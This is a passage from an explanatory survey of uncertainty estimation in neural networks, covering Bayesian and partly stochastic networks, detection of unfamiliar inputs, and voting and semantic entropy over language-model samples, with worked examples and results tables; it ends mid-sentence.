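### Random weights for ignorance, random inputs for noise

A network can also use both kinds of randomness for different purposes. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the model

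y = f(x, z; w) + ε

where the weights w come from an approximate posterior, z is a random input and ε is noise added to the output. All examples share the same weights, so more examples can reduce the uncertainty about w, which is epistemic. Each example has its own z and ε, and learning their values for one example doesn't help predict the next. Their randomness therefore represents aleatoric uncertainty. In the coin example, w corresponds to the shared seed and z to the fresh one.

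The variance of the prediction splits into two terms:

variance of y = variance over w of (mean of y given w) + average over w of (variance of y given w)

One example is y = w(x + z) + ε, where w is 1 or 3 with equal probability, z has mean 0 and variance 0.25, and ε has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 2, the mean of y is 2 if w = 1 and 6 if w = 3, so the variance of the means is 4. The noise variance is 1² × 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if w = 1 and 3² × 0.25 + 1 = 3.25 if w = 3, for an average of 2.25.

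| Input | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| x = 4 | 16 | 2.25 | 18.25 |

For a real network, we can estimate both terms by drawing many sets of weights and, for each set, many values of z and ε.

Depeweg and colleagues used the corresponding entropy split to choose which inputs to label next. On two artificial problems, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a better log predictive density on test data after 150 rounds than choosing by total uncertainty (−1.79 against −1.92, and 1.18 against 0.57). On a third, where both kinds of uncertainty were high in the same places, the choice made little difference. The split also depended on the approximation, and was similar to the one from HMC with their preferred training objective but not with ordinary variational inference.

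The data alone may not determine how much of the variation belongs to the weights and how much to the random input. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that this can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the true weight in y = w(x + z) + ε is 2. A weight of 2.5 fits every training example equally well if we replace each z with 0.8z − 0.2x, because

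2.5 × (x + 0.8z − 0.2x) = 2(x + z)

If the inputs have an average square of 1 and z has a variance of 0.25, the replacement values have an average square of only 0.20. The prior on z therefore favours them, and this advantage adds up over the examples, whereas the prior on w applies only once. So more data can make the wrong explanation look better. On new inputs, the network draws z independently of x, and its predictions average 2.5x instead of 2x.

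Yacoby and colleagues prove that the most probable combination of weights and random inputs can be wrong in this way even with unlimited data. They also found that mean-field variational inference often produced poor predictions and uncertainty estimates in practice. To correct this, they enforce during training that z is independent of x and follows its prior, which improved results on artificial and real data.

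Even a correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what we measure. In an example from Yacoby and colleagues, a network predicts a patient's response to a treatment, and z could represent the patient's stress level. If doctors recorded stress, it would be part of x, and the variation it causes would no longer count as noise. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly describe the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

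### How many weights need to be random?

Some Bayesian networks keep most of their weights fixed to save computation. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, argue that this doesn't have to make them worse. They prove that a wide enough network with n random biases, or n random inputs, can approximate any continuous distribution of an outcome made up of n numbers.

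For example, suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x. If the random input r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then rx has this distribution. For other distributions, the network has to learn a different function of r and x, but the distribution of r can stay the same. Some units must remain deterministic, because a layer with only noisy weights can lose information about the input.

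The theorem does not establish whether training will find the right function, how wide the network must be, or how much data it needs. It also covers only the distribution of outcomes for one input at a time, so a network can give the right distribution for every single toss and still make the wrong joint prediction, as the two coins show. For classification the theorem adds little, since a deterministic network can output the class probabilities directly.

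The experiments show that partly random networks can be trained successfully. The table gives results for a 28-layer image classifier that uses mean-field variational inference and five samples per prediction.

| Random weights | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Log loss, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Log loss, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
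| First layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Last block and last layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

Making all weights random gave the worst results, even though Sharma and colleagues used tuned settings for that network and not for the partly random ones. With the Laplace approximation, a network with random first and last layers did slightly better than a fully random one, despite having 900 times fewer random weights. The best choice of which weights to make random differed between methods. These tests all scored single predictions, so they don't show whether a few random weights are also enough for good joint predictions.

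*Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that fixing some weights helps partly because it removes symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Ten hidden units in a layer can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a fully random network's posterior contains many copies of the same solution. Fixing suitable weights makes the units distinguishable, which leaves fewer copies for the approximate posterior to cover.

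## Which approach notices unfamiliar inputs?

Most of the results so far were measured on new inputs of the same kind as the training data. In use, a network also receives blurred photographs, data from patients at another hospital, or images of objects that belong to none of its classes. Researchers call such a difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift.

A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, so the network should stay as accurate as it can and lower its confidence to match its accuracy. If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, none of its labels is correct, and it should flag the input as unfamiliar.

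### How to score detection

To flag unfamiliar inputs, we need a score that is higher for them than for familiar ones, such as the mutual information or 1 minus the confidence. The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half.

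Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the familiar input usually has the higher score.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 doesn't change it. A network can therefore have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or a low AUROC and good calibration.

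### Confidence far from the data

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes its class scores by a linear formula within each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the differences between the scores keep growing. The softmax then pushes the confidence towards 1. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens for almost every input, so these networks give nearly full confidence to inputs far from their training data. Dividing the scores by a constant does not prevent this, because the differences still grow without limit.

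Random weights can stop the rise. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that with two classes and Gaussian weights, the confidence is approximately

sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the mean of the score over the random weights and v is its variance. Far from the data, moving ten times further away makes m about ten times larger and v about a hundred times larger. The fraction therefore approaches a fixed value instead of growing forever.

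The table applies the formula to a classifier with one weight, whose mean is 1.

| Input | Fixed weight | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| x = 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 | 0.83 |
| x = 100 | 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.83 |

The proof needs random weights only in the last layer, and they do not have to follow a posterior. The Gaussian always limits the confidence, but it must be wide enough, because a narrow Gaussian gives a limit too close to 1 to be useful.

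Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation of the last layer, which fits a Gaussian around that layer's trained weights. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its confidence could be used to detect three kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, single network | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Rooms and other scenes | 0.919 | 0.927 |
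| Random noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |

The single network was more confident on the amplified noise than on familiar photographs in 89% of pairs. The random last layer corrected this completely, but it made little difference for unfamiliar photographs, which are much closer to the training data. It took 1.7 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the single network and at least 100 seconds for Laplace approximations of all layers.

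The correction did not always work. In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the last-layer method still had an average confidence of 99.9% on amplified noise, and its AUROC was only 0.10. An approximation that covered all layers and included correlations between weights had an AUROC of 0.97.

These results also depend partly on tuning. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior so that confidence was high on familiar images and low on random noise, so they had already used noise as an example of an unfamiliar input. A wider prior lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on familiar photographs fell from 96% to 76%, although the answers stayed the same.

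### Too certain between clusters

An unfamiliar input can also lie between groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some common approximations cannot express much uncertainty there. Their proof covers networks that predict a number and have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Suppose training data lie at two points on opposite sides of the origin, and the variance of the prediction is 0.01 at both. A mean-field Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent, limits the variance to the sum, 0.02, at any point between them that is closer to the origin than either. Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units limits it to 0.01 there. No choice of prior or training method can raise these limits.

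The reason is easiest to see if we hold the first layer fixed. The output is then a weighted sum of the hidden units, and if the output weights are independent, its variance is

variance of the output = sum over units of (variance of the weight × unit's output²) + variance of the bias

A ReLU unit's squared output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises increasingly steeply on the other. A sum of such curves cannot have a hump between two low points. Correlated weights can produce one, because their errors may cancel out near the data and add up elsewhere.

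The limitation comes from the approximation rather than from Bayesian inference itself. On data with two clusters, HMC (the most accurate sampling method) and exact inference for an infinitely wide network both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the linearized Laplace approximation also did far better than mean-field inference and that standard benchmarks do not adequately test for uncertainty between clusters.

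The proof does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues show that with two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle match any continuous mean and variance. In their tests, however, trained networks of all depths often underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters by about a factor of ten. This happened even when training started from weights that gave the right uncertainty, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

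*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favorable example, in which the predictions of a mean-field network with three hidden layers were clearly less certain between clusters, though still more certain than HMC's.

The problem can make choosing which examples to label by their uncertainty worse than choosing at random. Foong and colleagues started with 5 labelled examples from a data set on ship engines and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. The table shows the typical error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

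| Method | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The mean-field network with one hidden layer never chose an example from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre.

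### When an accurate posterior does worse

A better approximation does not always help. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines why HMC can fail on corrupted images. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a 20-layer network sampled by HMC was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs.

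Their explanation starts with pixels that never vary, such as the corners of MNIST images, which are always black. These pixels have a value of 0, so the weights attached to them don't affect any training prediction. The posterior of these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and their values are random in each sample. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights moves them to 0 instead.

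Suppose 100 such pixels feed into a hidden unit, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption raises all these pixels to 0.5, the unit's input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5, whereas in the single network it doesn't change.

The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. Noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or stretching an image mostly preserves them. This fits HMC's results, which were worst on noisy images and best on rotated or stretched ones. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training.

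As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer a prior with little variance along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in most of their tests, though HMC still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

These results concern accuracy. The random weights that make the answers less accurate also make the samples disagree, which could help to flag corrupted images. The new prior removes much of this disagreement, so it may improve accuracy but make corrupted images harder to detect.

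### Uncertainty depends on the prior over functions

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) questions whether even exact Bayesian inference should be expected to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, if only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere, a few examples from one small region reveal which is right. The uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including far from the data.

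Whether uncertainty increases away from the data depends on which functions are plausible under the prior. Under one well-known prior, the RBF kernel, function values are closely related only at nearby inputs. Suppose every value has a prior variance of 1 and we observe the exact value at x = 1. With a length scale of 1, the variance is then 0.22 at x = 1.5, 0.63 at x = 2 and 0.98 at x = 3. If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, the same observation fixes the slope and leaves no uncertainty anywhere.

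A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, but rarely one like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and found that the uncertainty of common designs did not reflect where the training data lay. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results. The one-weight classifier is a simple example, since every value of its weight gives the same prediction at x = 0, even if no training example lies nearby.

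Some unusual designs, such as networks with cosine units, behave much like the RBF kernel. But D'Angelo and Henning argue that this behavior hurts generalization, because a prior that helps a network generalize beyond its training examples also reduces its uncertainty there.

A defender of Bayesian networks can argue that certainty far from the data is justified if the prior is right. In the example with two functions, the data then determine the answer everywhere. The network's uncertainty measures how well the data determine the answer under its assumptions, not whether the input is unfamiliar. This is most dangerous when the assumptions hold only near the training data, because the network can then be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

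### Disagreement shrinks in large models

Averaging can also remove disagreement. Kirsch (2024) shows this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* by dividing networks into groups, averaging the predictions within each group and measuring how much the groups disagree. If the probabilities from single networks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages from groups of nine have a standard deviation of 0.1. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value.

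The disagreement has only moved inside the groups. The mutual information splits exactly:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

With an explicit ensemble, we can recover the full disagreement by comparing the individual networks. Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may also act like an ensemble, because it averages over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then show little disagreement, because this averaging would hide the differences within each network.

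In networks trained on MNIST, disagreement shrank as width increased and accuracy stayed about the same, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly. Clothing still tended to get higher disagreement scores than digits, so the main danger would be using a threshold chosen for a narrower network. With groups of large networks trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly fell as the groups grew.

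Kirsch recovered some of the hidden disagreement by splitting trained networks, including large image classifiers, into varied sub-networks. This supports the explanation, but Kirsch notes that other causes could produce the same pattern.

### Recent measurements

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues published an early comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. Deep ensembles did better than more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks, and they are still the standard baseline for newer methods.

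Toure and Stephens (2026) compare them with a much smaller Bayesian network in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. This network replaces each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices of random numbers. A 256-by-512 matrix has 131,072 weights, but at rank 16 the two thin matrices contain only 12,288 numbers. Weights in the same row or column share some of these numbers, so they vary together, unlike the weights in a mean-field Gaussian.

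One test used small transformers trained on SST-2, a set of film review excerpts labelled as positive or negative. The unfamiliar inputs were news articles from AG News, and the detection score was mutual information. The results are averages over four training runs, except for the group of five low-rank networks, which Toure and Stephens trained only once.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | AUROC | Stored numbers |
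|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 82.5% | 0.066 | 0.434 | 0.66 | 49.6 million |
| SWAG | 80.8% | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.61 | 208.4 million |
| One low-rank network | 80.5% | 0.166 | 0.523 | 0.64 | 1.5 million |
| Five low-rank networks | 81.4% | 0.054 | 0.415 | 0.73 | 7.4 million |

A single low-rank network stored 3% as many numbers as the deep ensemble and detected news articles almost as well, but its calibration was much worse. Combining five low-rank networks gave the best calibration and detection. Zhan and colleagues warn that a single run can be misleading, although the gain in AUROC is about three times the standard deviation between runs of one low-rank network.

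All of these AUROC values are low for such an obvious difference in subject. At 0.66, the score ranks a film review as less familiar than a news article in about a third of pairs. The paper gives a single deterministic network an AUROC of 0.5 only because the network's mutual information is always zero. The network's confidence could have been used as the score instead, so the test does not show that random weights do better than a deterministic network.

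Toure and Stephens ran two further tests. In one, networks trained to predict deaths among adult intensive care patients had to detect records of newborns. In the other, networks trained to forecast air pollution in Beijing had to detect data from Guangzhou, which has a different climate.

| Method | AUROC, news articles | AUROC, newborns | AUROC, Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
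| One low-rank network | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| SWAG | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

No method detected unfamiliar inputs best on every dataset, and good detection did not guarantee good probabilities. On the patient data, the low-rank network was best at detecting newborns but had a worse log loss on adults than the ensemble (0.433 versus 0.300). On the air pollution data, the ensemble was best at detecting inputs from Guangzhou, but its prediction intervals for Beijing contained the true value only 31% of the time, compared with 79% for the low-rank network.

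How much the samples disagree also depends on settings that engineers choose by testing. Toure and Stephens report that a very weak prior penalty can make the samples agree almost completely, and that a higher rank generally improves detection but worsens calibration.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not require random numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but they also give top ratings for detection to some deterministic methods that need only one run. One such method measures how far the network's internal values for an input lie from the typical values of each class, so it assesses unfamiliarity directly instead of inferring it from disagreement among predictions.

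### Why a voting network may not notice

Nothing in the training of a voting network makes its samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The loss depends only on the combined prediction for training examples, so the seed's effect on predictions for other inputs is a by-product of training.

Suppose each training input x is either 1, labeled positive, or −1, labeled negative. The network computes a score from x and a seed r, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and outputs the score's sign. The table shows the share of votes for "positive" under three possible formulas for the score.

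| Score | Vote share at x = 1 | Vote share at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x + r | 84% | 100% |
| x + rx | 84% | 84% |
| x + rx³ | 84% | 50% |

All three formulas have the same training loss because their scores have the same distribution at 1 and at −1. Far from the data, the votes can become unanimous, stay as they were or split evenly. The ball classifier's vote share also approaches a limit there, which depends on the engineer's choice of coin.

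A Bayesian network also cannot determine which formula is right from the training examples alone. Where there are no examples, its prior determines how much the samples vary, which may be too much or too little. A voting network has no explicit prior, so its design and the course of training determine this variation. An epinet has a fixed random part that serves as a prior.

A voting network might still detect some unfamiliar inputs by accident. If no class has a high score, even small random changes can alter the winner, which makes the vote closer. Such detection is unlikely with a network like Sieradzki and colleagues' hypernetwork, whose weights hardly depended on the seed.

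Sieradzki and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs from the same collections as the training data, so their results do not show how the votes change when the inputs are unfamiliar. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who got a mixed result on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but they compared separately trained networks rather than samples from a voting network.

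## What do repeated answers from a language model say about its confidence?

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is the most widely used method of voting over random runs. It runs a language model many times on the same question and returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no special training. The weights stay fixed, and only the random choice of words differs between runs.

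### Voting over chains of reasoning

The model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The vote counts only the final answers, which helps because many chains can lead to the same answer. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 3% and ends in 17, while thousands of less probable chains end in 18 and have a total probability of 60%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, may follow the first chain and give 17. A vote over many samples almost always gives 18.

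According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored answers, 8 of them right. A vote among nine answers drawn from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are identical, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

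The vote share also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax. Suppose a model answers with the single word "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1. The long-run vote share of "yes" is 64% at a temperature of 0.7, 69% at 0.5 and nearly 100% close to 0. Most of the studies below used temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so their levels of agreement are not directly comparable.

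### How well does agreement predict correctness?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) examined 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students on a university course collected 50 answers per question in each test.

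The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The table shows some of the results for GPQA.

| Model | Majority answers right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Calibration error |
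|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement and the worst calibration. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority was wrong about half the time. However, GPT-4.1 answered without writing out its reasoning first, and written reasoning clearly improved the results for the mini version. Ding also notes that a few GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

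Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, which was the same for every sample. In a test with 48 questions, shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer from 50% to 29%, and the majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Using a new order for each sample would turn some of this false agreement into disagreement.

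A smaller test collected ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from newer Anthropic models. Majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest agreement, but its majority answer was right slightly less often than Sonnet's (58% against 63%). The gap is only about two questions, so the ranking is uncertain. The prompts also asked for direct answers, although these models reason internally to some extent.

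Even complete agreement can mean very different things on different questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed.

| Question set | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

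Recalibrating the vote shares on MedQA would give a unanimous answer a confidence of 87%. On MedXpertQA, whose questions are much harder, unanimous answers were right only 21% of the time.

Giving the model new information exposed more of these mistakes than asking it to reconsider. When the researchers repeated the questions with retrieved evidence against the unanimous answer, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. When they told the model to argue against the answer without giving it any evidence, none of 746 majority answers changed.

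### When does voting lower accuracy?

Voting favors the most common answer, so it lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong. In the math test mentioned earlier, from November 2026, Li and Long took nine samples for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

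On most of these problems, all nine samples were wrong, so voting could not have picked the right answer. The right answer was among the samples but lost the vote on only 6.6% of all problems for each model. The limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per sample may also have cut off some longer solutions.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of GPQA questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

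Both can be true because most losses are small, so a few large gains can outweigh them. If the right answer has a probability of 10% and a wrong answer is the most likely, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If the right answer is the most likely, with a probability of 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote of five samples with a single greedy answer, using models with at most about a billion weights. In eight tests, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven tests and lowered it by 3 in the other. In 80% to 90% of the cases where the vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of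 the five votes.

Agreement among the first few answers can help decide whether to take a larger vote. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most frequent answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes, and it used 63% to 71% as many samples. However, it did not avoid the questions on which voting does harm. Ding similarly found that stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing the error.

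The model's own probability for its final answer did not help to choose between samples either. In Qwen2.5-7B's samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. This is probably because the model has already written its reasoning by then, and the reasoning almost determines the letter. Most of the uncertainty shows up as differences between chains of reasoning rather than in the probability of a single chain's final letter.

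### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many newer models can produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests the effect of this reasoning using Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models in which users can switch it on or off without changing the weights. The models answered every question eight times in each mode.

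The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. For example, if five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, then 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, which gives 0.3. The table shows the averages for the version with 32 billion weights.

| Question set | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (math competition) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
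| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The version with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern on all five sets. Reasoning also makes mistakes rarer, so the versions with and without reasoning were wrong on different questions. But wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning when Althoubi compared only questions where both made at least two mistakes.

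Voting should help less when wrong answers are more alike, but the overall effect was small. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it, so similar mistakes had fewer chances to decide a vote when models reasoned. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reason and for those that don't.

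Althoubi also tested whether confident samples should get more weight in the vote. Seven weighting methods, eight models and five question sets gave 280 comparisons, and none showed a reliable improvement over counting each vote equally. Weighting changed the winner in only 1.5% of cases. For some confidence signals, the link to correctness even reversed. In the smaller Qwen3, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on.

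### Answering only when the samples agree

If agreement is a rough sign of correctness, we can use it to decide when to withhold an answer. Mehta (2026) tested this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* with agents, language models that take several steps and use tools. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA by searching for and reading documents. Each question requires facts from more than one document. The table compares a single run, a vote of three runs, and answering only when all three runs agree.

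| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

Voting gained at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that send an agent down a wrong path, so its mistakes repeat across runs. Three votes also give much less amplification than the 40 used with PaLM.

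Answering only when all runs agreed gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but it left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Many of the withheld answers were right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures in the table imply that the vote would have been right on about 73% of the questions where the three runs disagreed. Abstaining therefore makes sense mainly where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

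Agreement still separated wrong answers from right ones better than the confidence the models stated when asked. On 100 of the questions, the AUROC for agreement was between 0.65 and 0.74, while the AUROC for stated confidence was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance.

### Semantic entropy

Votes are easy to count when answers are numbers or letters, but ten sampled sentences may word the same answer in ten different ways. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which relies on grouping the samples by meaning. A second language model checks whether two answers follow from each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities, which we can estimate from each group's share of the samples or from the probabilities of the texts in it.

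The table shows the result for ten samples with ten different wordings, using shares of the samples.

| Meanings of the ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2.30 | 0 |
| Eight the same, two with another meaning | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| All different | 2.30 | 2.30 |

For multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy is the entropy of the vote shares. Since the weights are fixed, we cannot split it into an expected entropy and a mutual information, as we can for a Bayesian network. If a model is asked to name a prime number below 10, knows all four right answers and is equally likely to give each, its semantic entropy is 1.39. It would have the same entropy if it didn't know where a person was born and was equally likely to guess each of four places.

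Related measures skip the grouping and use the similarity of each pair of answers. Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty measures and found that two of these pairwise measures, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Deg measures how similar the answers are on average, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings. The tests covered general knowledge, school math and programming, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The best method varied between tasks, and larger models generally had lower uncertainty scores.

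None of these measures can detect an error that every sample repeats. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero whether all the samples give the same wrong answer or the same right one. Althoubi reports a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that all the samples shared from errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but the shared errors with an AUROC of only 0.46. The second value is below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more uncertain than errors that never vary. Tan and colleagues also found that shared errors were no rarer in larger models.

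The reasoning behind unanimous answers might still vary in a useful way. *Unanimously Wrong* calculated the semantic entropy of the explanations instead of the answers, but the AUROC was only slightly better than chance, at 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro.

### Random weights in language models

Sampling a model's weights could reveal some errors that sampling its words cannot, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time might give a different one with other plausible weights.

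Large language models have billions of weights, so most Bayesian methods randomize only a small addition to them. Engineers often adapt a trained model to a task with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a correction:

new weights = W + c × BA

Here c is a fixed number, and B and A are thin matrices. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but with a rank of 8, B and A together contain only 65,536. Training B and A on a small data set often makes the model overconfident.

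Several methods replace the single values of B and A with a distribution:

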